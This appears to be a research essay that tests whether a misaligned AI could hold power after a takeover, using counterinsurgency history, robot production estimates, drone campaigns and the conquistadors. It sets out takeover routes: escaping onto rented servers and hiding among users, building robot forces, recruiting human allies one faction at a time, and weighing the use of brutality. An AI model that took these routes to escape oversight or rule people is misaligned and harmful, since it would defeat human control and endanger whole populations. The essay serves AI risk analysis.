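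Edelstein finds that an occupation generally has to last a long time to succeed, but that long occupations tend to provoke a nationalist reaction. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the famous successes, which Edelstein attributes to unusual geopolitical circumstances. Both countries had reason to fear the Soviet Union more than they resented the Americans, and both could expect the occupation to end. An AI that had taken over the whole world would share no common enemy with the people it ruled, and they would have no reason to expect it to leave.

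### The cases that never reached the lists

All four samples leave out places where control was easy. People seldom rebel if they expect to be arrested within a week, and historians don't count a plot as an insurgency if police end it with ten arrests. Arreguín-Toft includes only wars with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so his 30% is the weak side's success rate in conflicts that became large wars. The chance that a strong ruler loses control of a randomly chosen province is presumably much lower, which fits the ICRC's estimate that fewer than 1% of people live under an armed group's full control.

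Edelstein's sample in *Occupational Hazards* excludes occupations meant to establish a colony, attempts at annexation and United Nations missions, according to the Austrian Ministry of Defence's summary. This makes sense for someone studying Iraq in 2004, since the United States did not plan to keep the country. But it weakens the comparison with AI, because an AI that meant to stay for good would have more in common with the excluded conquerors, some of whom ruled for generations with few troops of their own.

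*Paths to Victory* has nearly the opposite bias. Paul and his colleagues started with 71 insurgencies and dropped the ones they thought were decided by the end of colonialism or apartheid, regardless of what the armies did. Governments lost nearly all of these, so leaving them out raises their success rate. The exclusion is defensible, but it removes some of the best examples of a strong state losing to people who no longer accepted its right to rule.

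Despite these gaps, the record supports part of premise 2. Once a serious insurgency has begun, the government has a nearly even chance of winning, and being much richer or better armed doesn't guarantee victory. The record doesn't support the broader claim that most attempts to hold territory fail.

### Twenty per thousand

The 30 soldiers in the imaginary village amount to 60 per 1,000 inhabitants, a ratio no army could maintain across a whole country. The best-known estimate of what an army needs is much lower. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the RAND analyst James Quinlivan compared past operations by their force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Britain had reached about 20 in Malaya and Northern Ireland. Military planners turned this figure into a rule, and the 2006 counterinsurgency manual of the US Army and Marine Corps describes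 20 per 1,000 as the usual minimum.

The rule of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents gives 160 million for a world of 8 billion people. That number isn't very reliable, because the rule started as a description of a few campaigns. Jeffrey Friedman tested it in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) with data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found no reliable threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or any other ratio, above which a government could expect to win.

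Numbers may still matter. Governments tend to send more troops where they are already in trouble, which makes large forces look less effective than they are. A national average also hides where the troops are, and 20 soldiers who stay in a village are more effective than 20 who sleep in a fort an hour away. *Paths to Victory* used data too coarse to settle the question of ratios, but it found that no government won unless it was strong enough, by the decisive phase of the war, to make the insurgents fight as guerrillas instead of as a regular army.

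Afghanistan fell short of the rule even at the height of the war. In 2011 there were roughly 130,000 foreign troops in the country and 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police, for a population of about 30 million:

(130,000 + 300,000) ÷ 30,000 ≈ 14 per 1,000.

Foreign troops alone numbered about 4 per 1,000. To reach 20, the coalition and the Afghan government would have needed another 170,000 people. The real ratio was probably below 14 per 1,000, because some Afghan commanders listed soldiers who did not exist and kept their pay.

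In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops. In August 2021 the Taliban captured almost all the provincial capitals in less than two weeks, and they entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American troops had left. Afghan government forces greatly outnumbered the Taliban on paper, but many units surrendered or went home with little fighting. Kalyvas's mechanism helps to explain why. A policeman who expects the Taliban to run his district next month has a strong reason to make a deal with them today, and each deal makes other policemen more certain that the Taliban will win.

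The coalition might not have won with 20 per 1,000 either. The Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan, and Connable and Libicki found that insurgents did better when a neighbour willingly gave them sanctuary. The Afghan government also struggled to persuade its soldiers that it was worth dying for. In *Paths to Victory*, governments lost all 17 cases in which the researchers judged that commitment was lacking, including some in which a foreign ally had supplied professional, well-motivated troops.

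### Whether armies lose because they hold back

Some people think these defeats are largely self-inflicted. In "Dead End", a 2007 essay in *Harper's Magazine*, the strategist Edward Luttwak argues that an occupier can suppress an insurgency if it is willing to frighten civilians more than the insurgents do. He cites the Romans, the Ottomans and the German army in the Second World War. On this view, the United States lost in Vietnam and struggled in Iraq because it would not terrorize civilians as they did. The argument matters for AI because a misaligned system might have no moral objection to massacring civilians and no voters who would object.

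The German example is weaker than it looks. Hardly any modern army has shown less restraint than the Germans did in the occupied Soviet Union. Yet Kalyvas cites historians who describe large "twilight zones" there, where neither the Germans nor the partisans had lasting control. German troops entered some of these areas only occasionally, to seize food or round up labourers. The army's manual for fighting partisans stressed the importance of the population's attitude.

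In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall compared villages in Chechnya that Russian forces shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages they did not shell. Afterwards, insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled villages relative to the others. This result is hard to dismiss as a coincidence because Russian gunners often fired without any particular target, so whether they hit a village had little to do with how many rebels it contained. Dell and Querubin found the opposite effect for American bombing in Vietnam.

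Alexander Downes offers a way to reconcile such results in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007). He argues that violence against civilians can defeat guerrillas when the population is small, the territory is limited and the guerrillas can't get outside help. His main example is the South African War of 1899–1902, in which Britain burned Boer farms and moved the families into camps. According to Arreguín-Toft, as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, more than the number of soldiers killed in combat on both sides. The remaining Boer fighters surrendered. Chechnya, with about a million people, also fits Downes's conditions fairly well. South Vietnam fits them less well because it had many more people and a long land border, and its guerrillas had a sponsor in the north.

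The aftermath of the Boer surrender supports Luttwak less. Britain had won the war, but it needed white South Africans to help run the country, and in 1910 a former Boer general became its first prime minister. Arreguín-Toft concludes that brutality can be effective as a military strategy but always backfires if the aim is long-term political control. "Always" is too strong, since Russia still controls Chechnya, though through a local strongman. But France's war in Algeria fits his argument. French troops used torture to break the insurgents' network in Algiers in 1957. When the public found out, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, and by 1962 France had given the country up.

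In the RAND data, brutal governments also lost more often. Paul and his colleagues use the label "crush them" for governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment. Of the 33 that did so, 23 lost. By subtraction, the other 26 won 18 and lost 8, a success rate of 69% compared with 30%. Some of this gap probably arises because governments become more brutal when they are already losing. An earlier analysis, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012), found that repression often won a phase of a war but usually not the war itself.

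Jacqueline Hazelton (2021), in *Bullets Not Ballots*, disputes the comforting view that governments win by ruling well. She re-examines five campaigns often cited in its support, in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, El Salvador and the Dhofar region of Oman. In her account, governments won them by using force against civilians and buying off rival elites, not through democratic reform. These elites could bring others over to the government's side. Her cases are all victories, so they can't show how often the same methods fail, but they do show that the winners were less gentle than military manuals suggest.

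This evidence suggests that ruthlessness would help an AI in some places but not others. An AI that ruled the whole world would fully meet one of Downes's conditions, because no foreign government would be left to arm the rebels. It would fail the other two, because its opponents could hide among 8 billion people and in any mountain range on Earth. It could try to subdue one small region at a time, but people elsewhere would see what was coming.

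An AI would also have practical reasons for restraint. Suppose it needs the 2,000 engineers at a chip plant, and someone in the nearby town blows up a transformer. Punishing the town at random might kill some of the engineers and would give the rest a reason to leave or to join the bombers. The AI would face the same problem as the army in the imaginary village, even if it didn't care about the victims. It would lose this reason for restraint once it no longer needed anyone in the town. Arreguín-Toft observes that guerrilla warfare depends on some restraint by the stronger side, because guerrillas leave their farms and families in the enemy's hands. They would be unlikely to defeat an enemy that wanted to destroy the whole population, and "there would be no one left to win for" if that enemy succeeded.

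### Defeat, misrule and loss of interest

A strong state can fail to hold territory in three ways. It can fail to win the war, as Italy did in Ethiopia in 1896. It can win the fighting but fail to govern, as France did after the Battle of Algiers. Or it can decide that the territory is not worth the lives and money needed to hold it. Most long wars involve some of each, but critics of takeover scenarios often cite Vietnam, Algeria and Afghanistan as if the same thing had gone wrong in each. An AI would not be equally vulnerable to all three kinds of failure.

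Loss of interest is the failure a misaligned AI would be least likely to share with states. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they have less at stake. The weak side is fighting for survival, while the strong side can go home, and its voters or rival leaders eventually insist that it does. Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but North Vietnam's leaders expected American public opinion to end the war and were prepared to wait. Waiting would probably fail against an AI that believed people would shut it down if it lost. The AI would also have no electorate to demand a withdrawal and no home country to withdraw to.

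However, Arreguín-Toft points out that power is a bad guide to resolve, since American leaders came to believe their country's credibility depended on Vietnam. Mack's argument also applies to dictatorships, where rival elites can force a withdrawal. If several AI systems shared power, some of them might refuse to keep supporting a war that mainly benefited another. An AI might well abandon a region it had no use for, but if the people there could not threaten anything it needed, that would be a sensible way to save resources rather than a defeat.

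Whether an AI could win the war depends mostly on how many machines it had and who else was armed, and states' records in past wars are little guide to this. An AI that had just escaped onto rented servers would be the weak side in Arreguín-Toft's terms, and might do best by copying the guerrillas. It could avoid open confrontation and wait for its opponents to lose patience, while hiding among ordinary computer users so that humans would have to work out which ones were the AI.

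Failure to govern is the limit that would apply most directly to an AI. If it needed people's work, it would have to find the few who were sabotaging it without driving the others to join them. It would also have to keep a presence in each place long enough for people to believe it would stay. Being more intelligent than the French or American forces would help it choose targets, but 30 guards posted in one village still could not protect people in the next valley.

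The places an AI needed most might be among the easier ones to hold. Chip plants and large data centres are mostly in rich, urbanised countries, where insurgents have rarely won. But insurgents have failed there partly because of elected governments and decent public services, which an AI might not preserve, so that record may not be a reliable guide. The AI's opponents could also disable these sites without winning an insurgency. The IRA's 600 fighters never came close to driving Britain out of Northern Ireland, but they kept setting off bombs for decades, and a chip plant is much easier to disable than a government.

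## Whether robots and drones could replace soldiers and police

Armies don't have nearly enough people to put 30 guards in every village, but an AI with factories might be able to build robot guards. At military planners' rough ratio of 20 guards per 1,000 inhabitants, it would need 160 million robots to police the world.

### How long 160 million robots would take

Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots (robots with arms, legs and roughly human proportions) in the first year, that output doubles every year, and that no robot ever breaks. After *n* years the total is

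10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1),

which reaches 160 million after about 14 years. Half of those robots come from the last year alone, when the factories make 82 million, nearly as many as the cars and lorries the world now makes in a year.

The industry has already passed that starting point. Fortune (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026, while TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 19,100. TechNode (2026) reports a projection of 60,000 for the whole year. The table shows how many years it would take to reach 160 million from different starting points, still assuming that no robots break.

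| Starting output per year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | 26 |
| 60,000 (projection for 2026) | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 1 million | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 12 million (AI 2027's robot zones at the end of 2028) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The time needed to reach 160 million robots depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting number. Starting with six times as many robots shortens that time by less than three years if output doubles annually, while a doubling time of two years instead of one adds about a decade. Shipments have recently been doubling about every six months, but young industries often grow quickly because they start from almost nothing. TechNode's projection of 500,000 a year by 2030 implies a doubling time of about 16 months. At that pace, reaching 160 million would take about 14 years from 2026.

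While output doubles every year, breakdowns would hardly delay reaching 160 million robots, because most of the robots would be new. A three-year lifespan would add about two months, and a one-year lifespan would add a year. Lifespan matters much more once growth stops. If robots lasted three years, keeping 160 million in service would take 53 million replacements a year, and if output levelled off at 10 million a year, there would never be more than 30 million in service.

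The requirement could also be too high, because the ratio of 20 per 1,000 is for people, who sleep, take leave and go home after a shift. If one robot could do the work of three people, 53 million robots would be enough. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would reach that level about a year and a half sooner.

### Why humanoids may be the wrong thing to count

Few of today's humanoid robots do anything like a police officer's job. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, research or producing training data, while 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. TechNode, however, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. The two may classify uses differently, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

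A human shape helps a robot climb stairs, open doors and sit in car seats. But a fixed camera can watch a street, a wheeled vehicle can block a road, and a flying drone can follow a car. The number and kind of machines an AI would need depend on which of three tasks it wants them to do.

*Destroying* means finding a target and hitting it. *Denying access* means making a place too dangerous for an opponent to enter or use. *Policing* means getting the people who live in a place to follow rules every day, without killing them or driving them out. One drone might destroy a lorry full of explosives, and a few drones taking turns might close the road to all lorries. But neither tactic would reveal who is stealing copper from a nearby substation, because the thief uses the road for the same reasons as everyone else.

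An AI that wanted to hold only key sites would mostly need to keep people out. If it posted 500 machines at each of 10,000 data centres, power stations and factories, it would need 5 million. If factories made 60,000 machines in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would reach that total in a little over six years. Ruling 8 billion people would require policing, and it is much less clear that more machines would be enough for that.

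### When armies replaced soldiers with vehicles

Armies have already replaced many of their soldiers with machines, and some evidence suggests that this made them worse at fighting insurgents. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) compared 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each involving guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Before the First World War, great powers defeated the insurgents in 81% of cases and other states in 80%. Afterwards, great powers defeated them in 40% of cases and other states in 33%.

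Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanization caused "information starvation", meaning that armies learned less about local people. Most nineteenth-century armies lived off the land, so soldiers had to go into villages to buy, demand or steal supplies. In the process they learned who ran each village and who hated whom. From about 1917, armies relied increasingly on trucks, tanks and aircraft, which needed fuel and spare parts that villages couldn't supply. Soldiers moved onto large bases, and more of them maintained machines. Armies therefore had less contact with local people and found it harder to solve the identification problem.

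The drop in win rates is weak evidence for this on its own, because nationalism, mass media and the end of colonial rule also changed war in the twentieth century. A better test compares armies within the later period. For 167 wars after 1917, Lyall and Wilson sorted armies into four groups by their number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before the war, from more than 833 down to 108 or fewer. Going from the least to the most mechanised group was associated with a 50% lower probability of victory, with a wide margin of error (7% to 89%). The link remained after they allowed for terrain, distance, national power, foreign support for the rebels and the decade of the war.

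Substantial foreign support for the rebels was a bigger factor than mechanisation, and was associated with an 87% lower probability of government victory. Being a foreign occupier was associated with a 59% lower probability, and people almost anywhere might see a ruling AI as an occupier.

Lyall and Wilson also found that governments that used more than 25 helicopters won only 4 of 32 wars after 1945, while the rest won 41 of 103. This result is less convincing because governments may send helicopters to the wars that are already hardest to win.

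To examine the mechanism, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers. The 101st had one vehicle, usually unarmoured, for every 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force that included the 4th had 75% more soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, most of them in vehicles. Lyall and Wilson judged the 101st relatively successful and the 4th relatively unsuccessful.

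They call this comparison only suggestive. They surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, and the 4th had to control Tikrit, the home area of many of Saddam Hussein's generals. The more successful division also had more helicopters (161 against 96), which fits poorly with the helicopter result.

A later study, Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines?* (2023), compared civilian deaths across years within the same conflict, using data from 1989 to 2016. It found no clear relationship between a government's armoured vehicles and the number of civilians it deliberately killed. More killings might be expected if mechanised armies can't identify insurgents and punish whole villages instead. Rebels did kill more civilians when the government had more armour. Mehrl suggests that armour makes governments stronger but less well informed, and that weakened rebels turn to coercing civilians. This is plausible, but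 finding no clear relationship for governments doesn't show that armour had two opposite effects on their killings that cancelled out.

Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes two studies of Iraq that he conducted with Jacob Walden. Mechanised American and British units caused fewer civilian casualties between 2004 and 2008 than units on foot. Van Wie, an American infantry officer, suggests that a crew behind armour has time to check a target before firing. This argument might apply even more strongly to robots, because an army that risks losing only a machine can let the other side shoot first.

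The other study includes an American tank brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and carried out close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its armour to clear insurgents out, then set up 12 outposts around the city and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie concludes that the way commanders use their forces matters more than how mechanised those forces are. The outposts probably weren't the only cause of the decline, though, because local Sunni tribes were turning against al-Qaeda at the same time.

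### Whether a machine that talks would have the same problem

Tanks are bad at gathering information because the people inside are cut off from the street. One soldier from the 101st pointed out that it is impossible to make eye contact at 20 or 30 miles an hour. A police robot could move at walking pace, speak the local dialect, remember every conversation and stay in the street all night.

An AI might also avoid a problem that human units had in Iraq. When soldiers were about to leave, Iraqis told them less, because they didn't yet trust the replacements. An AI could replace a damaged robot with one that had all the same records, and local people would have less reason to expect a withdrawal. The 101st also set up an anonymous telephone line for tips. An AI could run such a line and talk to thousands of callers at once, so the miller in the imaginary village could inform on the guerrillas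 without anyone seeing her near a soldier.

But conversation isn't enough to make people trust a ruler. The soldiers Lyall and Wilson interviewed thought people told them more when they could see that the soldiers shared their danger, which a robot doesn't. This may matter less than the soldiers thought, because in Kalyvas's account the miller talks when somebody can protect her. She might not care whether a robot risks anything if it can stop the guerrillas who come to her door at two in the morning. But if it can only film the guerrillas killing her, her neighbours will learn not to talk to it.

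Robots would also need a long supply line, because a village has no spare motors or batteries to sell. People who know that every machine shares what it hears might be more careful around all of them, or feed them lies about their own enemies. *Rage Against the Machines* is a strong warning about armoured vehicles that pass through a village, but it applies less to machines that stay there. No army has yet put enough machines among civilians long-term to test how well they would work.

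### Drones over Waziristan

American drones in Pakistan are the best evidence that machines can do some of the work of a large ground force. Between 2004 and 2014, the United States used them against al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban, mainly in Waziristan, a region on the Afghan border. Asfandyar Mir finds in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018) that through 2007 the campaign did little to stop either group from recruiting and expanding its bases. From 2008, both groups lost bases, fighters deserted and the groups began to split.

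Mir attributes the change to two abilities. One is legibility, here meaning knowing enough about the local population to find militants in it. The other is speed, because information about where someone is sleeping may be useless by the next night. In 2008 the United States greatly increased its surveillance, got more help from Pakistani intelligence and gave its forces wider authority to strike. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir contrasts this with Yemen, where until 2013 the United States did not watch targeted areas constantly, got little help from the local state and had stricter rules for strikes.

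*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), by Mir and Dylan Moore, estimated the programme's effect on violence. In the year before the expanded programme began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The expanded programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole drop. Much of it seems to have come from fear, as militants moved less, avoided phones and suspected one another of spying.

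This suggests that a fairly small number of machines can restrict many people if any of those people might be the next target. Mir (2018), in *Explaining Effectiveness in Modern Counterinsurgency*, makes a broader version of the argument using campaigns in India, Malaya, Kenya, Iraq and elsewhere. He argues that states with enough legibility and speed did well even when they had too few troops and did not win people over. If he is right, the figure of 160 million could be far too high for an AI, which could act on a tip in seconds without waiting for an official's approval.

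The drones made it hard for militants to operate in Waziristan, but they did not govern it. Pakistani ground forces then consolidated the gains. Mir writes that a local partner has to establish state control, and he doubted that strikes alone would stabilise Afghanistan, whose government was too weak to follow them up. Pakistani intelligence also supplied some of the information, so people still did part of the work that the machines seemed to have taken over.

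Mir found no clear rise in local recruitment after strikes that killed civilians, although some other researchers have found short-term increases in violence. Even if he is right, fear that keeps people indoors makes militants less dangerous but also stops civilians from doing necessary work, such as an electrician repairing a power station.

### What robots have held in Ukraine

Ukraine is short of infantry and has built tens of thousands of ground robots. They carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The robots mostly carry things. In one leading brigade, about 95% of their tasks involved supplies or evacuation and 2% involved combat, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

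Some robots have held ground. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes a remotely operated robot that held a position for 45 days, about two days at a time. Robots and drones have also retaken positions together. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that a five-man Russian squad slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied some small buildings. Operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots, with no Ukrainian troops nearby.

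The Ukrainian corps that has gone furthest with these machines wants them to replace about a third of its frontline soldiers by the end of 2026. But The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or trench as infantry can. They are also easy to lose. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him out.

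In a larger attack, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the result won't matter much because Ukraine is building so many more robots. But the attack shows that an AI trying to hold territory may face opponents who have machines too. Cheap drones would let a small group of rebels destroy its robots from a distance.

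Ukraine's robots are good evidence that machines can deny an opponent access to an area, but poor evidence about policing, because most civilians have left the places where the robots fight. A machine guarding a trench can treat almost anyone who approaches from the other side as an enemy, so it mostly avoids the problem of telling enemies from civilians. People still drive and repair these machines. An AI could take over the driving if its communications held up or the robots could act alone, but people or other machines would still have to do the repairs.

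### Hamas after two years of targeting

Gaza is a harder case because civilians lived throughout the territory. Before October 2023, Israel monitored Gaza with drones, phone intercepts and a border fence lined with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. On 7 October, Hamas disabled parts of this system and broke through the fence in many places.

During the war that followed, Israel used software to help choose targets. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

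Gaza came close to meeting Downes's conditions for defeating guerrillas by force. It has about 2 million people in 365 square kilometres, and Israel could cut off most outside supplies. By October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead. Hamas had lost most of its senior commanders and much of its ability to fire rockets. But Hamas had still kept hostages hidden for two years. Israeli forces rescued eight alive, and most of the other survivors came home through negotiated deals.

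When a ceasefire began that month, Hamas police and gunmen reappeared in areas that Israeli troops had left, and killed members of rival clans. Israel still held about half of the territory, but few Palestinians lived in that half.

Hamas survived partly because cameras and drones can't see into its tunnels. It also survived because Israeli troops often cleared a neighbourhood and left, and no other government moved in to replace it. In Waziristan, by contrast, the Pakistani army followed up the strikes. Gaza is therefore strong evidence that fast targeting does not by itself give a state control over a population. It is weaker evidence of what machines could do if they stayed in every street after the fighting, since Israel never tried that.

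### Whether machines could police people

Governments are mostly buying these machines to fight other armies. In September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

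The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. The mission does not include governing a population. Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army with longbows beat the French in 1415, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

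Machines can already do some police work, such as watching a street or blocking a road. At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots from one Ukrainian unit, but a soldier who surrenders has decided to cooperate. Police also have to judge which of two quarrelling neighbours is lying, or search a flat while the family shouts at them. An AI that is good at conversation might be able to handle the quarrel before it has a robot body capable of the search.

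Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about whether a ruler with robots would need to police anyone. One argues that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel people living nearby. Another replies that a ruler who only wants the ore doesn't need the population's support, as long as robots can hold the mine.

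Both could be right, because removing the population turns policing into the easier task of denying access. Once nobody lives near the mine, the robots can treat anyone who approaches as an enemy, as they do on the Ukrainian front. That wouldn't work while the AI still needed the miners. Robots could force them to work, but the miners would know ways to sabotage the equipment that the robots couldn't detect.

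## Who carries out the orders: local allies, human officials and AI copies

An AI without enough machines to police people could try to get other people to do it. Most conquerors have done this because they had too few soldiers of their own to watch everyone. But local princes, clerks and constables have their own aims. An AI might eventually avoid this problem by filling their posts with copies of itself, if the copies stayed loyal.

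### Why subordinates disobey

A king who orders a new tax can't collect it himself, so he faces the principal-agent problem. Collectors may steal, and soldiers whose pay is late may go home to bring in their crops. Small losses also add up as an order travels down. If five ranks separate the king from a village, and each carries out 90% of what it hears, the share that reaches the village is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%,

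although nobody along the way disobeyed very much.

Governors are a bigger danger than thieves. A governor needs enough troops to protect a frontier, and those troops may also be enough to overthrow the king. In 755 An Lushan, who commanded three of Tang China's frontier armies, rebelled and captured both of the dynasty's capitals. The dynasty retook them, but it left several former rebels in charge of provinces that then sent it little tax.

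Rulers can guard against disloyal agents, but this often means relying on other agents. China's last dynasty, the Qing, forbade magistrates to serve in their home provinces, where they might have conspired with relatives. Many magistrates therefore couldn't understand the local dialect and had to depend on clerks who had worked in the district for decades.

Many dictators have ruled large countries despite these problems. *Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d’État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, apparently a parody, applies a pessimistic argument about controlling AI to dictators. Armies and ministries pursue goals, they keep meeting new circumstances, and fear is an imprecise way to secure their loyalty. By that argument, rebellion should be the normal outcome in any country of more than about 150,000 people, and dictatorships should be rare in every period of history. The joke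 is aimed at pessimism about AI, but it also counts against a strong reading of premise 3, in which disloyal agents make large-scale rule unworkable.

However, dictators often lose power to their own generals. The state usually survives because the new ruler takes over the same army and tax offices. An AI that lost power to a rival would have failed, even if the rival governed well.

### Conquest one ally at a time

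The best historical reply to the objection is that very small forces have taken over very large populations by getting other people to fight for them. Kokotajlo uses this history in his 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, to argue against a picture of takeover he considers simplistic. In that picture, an AI starts in a laboratory with hardly any money or weapons, so it would need almost god-like technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

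In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean each started with a tiny force and took over a huge region or its main ports within a few years. Their weapons were better than their opponents' in some ways, but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo says they fought mostly with swords, and that their primitive guns took two minutes to reload. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They came close to being wiped out several times.

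He explains their success by describing takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror tries to become a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. He also defeats his rivals in battle one at a time, and each victory brings him allies for the next fight.

Suppose a newcomer with 500 soldiers lands among ten rival towns with 1,000 soldiers each. Together the towns outnumber him 20 to 1. But if he joins one town against another, his side has 1,500 soldiers against 1,000. If nobody dies and half of the beaten soldiers join him, the next town faces 2,000. He can keep defeating the towns one by one in this way, unless the remaining towns see what is happening and unite.

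According to Kokotajlo, Cortés's army was 98% native even while he was fighting the Aztecs, and he sent native armies against neighbouring states as soon as he had won. The 98% figure is, if anything, low. Estimates for the 1521 siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, range from 50,000 to 200,000 native allies alongside roughly 1,000 Spaniards, which would make the army 98% to 99.5% native.

The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) supports him on this. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the conquest in Restall's account as in many respects a civil war between natives, who had political plans of their own. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, were using the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards were using them. Restall also finds that Cortés followed a routine that Spanish and Portuguese expeditions had developed over about a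 century: find a native ally and an interpreter, and seize the local ruler in public. This makes luck or individual genius a less likely explanation. Times Higher Education's review, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, complains that earlier historians had already made many of Restall's points, but this criticizes his originality more than his account of the allies.

Restall attributes much of the Spaniards' success to disease, though. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan the year before it fell. In Peru it had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war over the succession. An AI's opponents might not be so weakened. But disease alone can't explain the victories. If smallpox had removed nine-tenths of the Aztecs' strength, they would still have far outnumbered the Spaniards, and it was killing Cortés's allies too. And Afonso's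 opponents had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese for centuries. His conquests were mostly ports, such as Goa and Malacca, so they are a better precedent for holding key sites than for ruling a population.

An AI could offer similar help to a government or militia that already had an enemy. Better intelligence might be enough, or cheap devices that make rifles more accurate, which Kokotajlo thinks could be a big advantage in battle. The soldiers who accepted this help would think they were fighting their own war. This is a good answer to the part of premise 2 that compares an AI's means with a state's, because the AI could use the state's means. It does not yet answer what the conqueror would control after winning.

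### What the conquerors controlled afterwards

In the discussion after the talk, one commenter argued that the conquistadors mostly left native power structures alone at first. They didn't speak the languages, so they worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. More direct control took an extremely long time to establish. Restall's book largely supports this. The Spanish settlers weren't farmers and depended on native communities for food, so they let those communities govern themselves.

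Restall also explains why the conquest looked more complete than it was. The king faced the principal-agent problem with his conquerors. The Crown rewarded them for finishing the conquest of a place, so they reported that they had finished even when they hadn't.

The last independent Maya city held out until 1697, 176 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. In 1847, the Maya of Yucatán pushed the colonial frontier back to its sixteenth-century limits, according to a passage on the "myth of completion" reproduced on the blog Far Outliers (2012). Some Maya states survived there into the early twentieth century. The commenter dates Mexico's last native rebellion against European control to 1933 but gives no source. That date matches the last skirmish of the same Yucatán conflict, but by then Mexico had been independent of Spain for more than a century. Revolts continued for centuries, though not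 all of them were against the conquerors' government.

Another commenter suspected that such loose control would cost more than it brought in. Kokotajlo replied that empires would never have grown if ruling territory usually lost money. Spain took so much wealth out of the Americas within a generation that it caused inflation in Europe, and it kept most of its mainland colonies for about three centuries. So a ruler can profit from a place for a long time without controlling most of what happens there. Spain could do this partly because a Maya army in the forests of Yucatán was no threat to Madrid, whereas rebels near a chip plant would be a threat to an AI.

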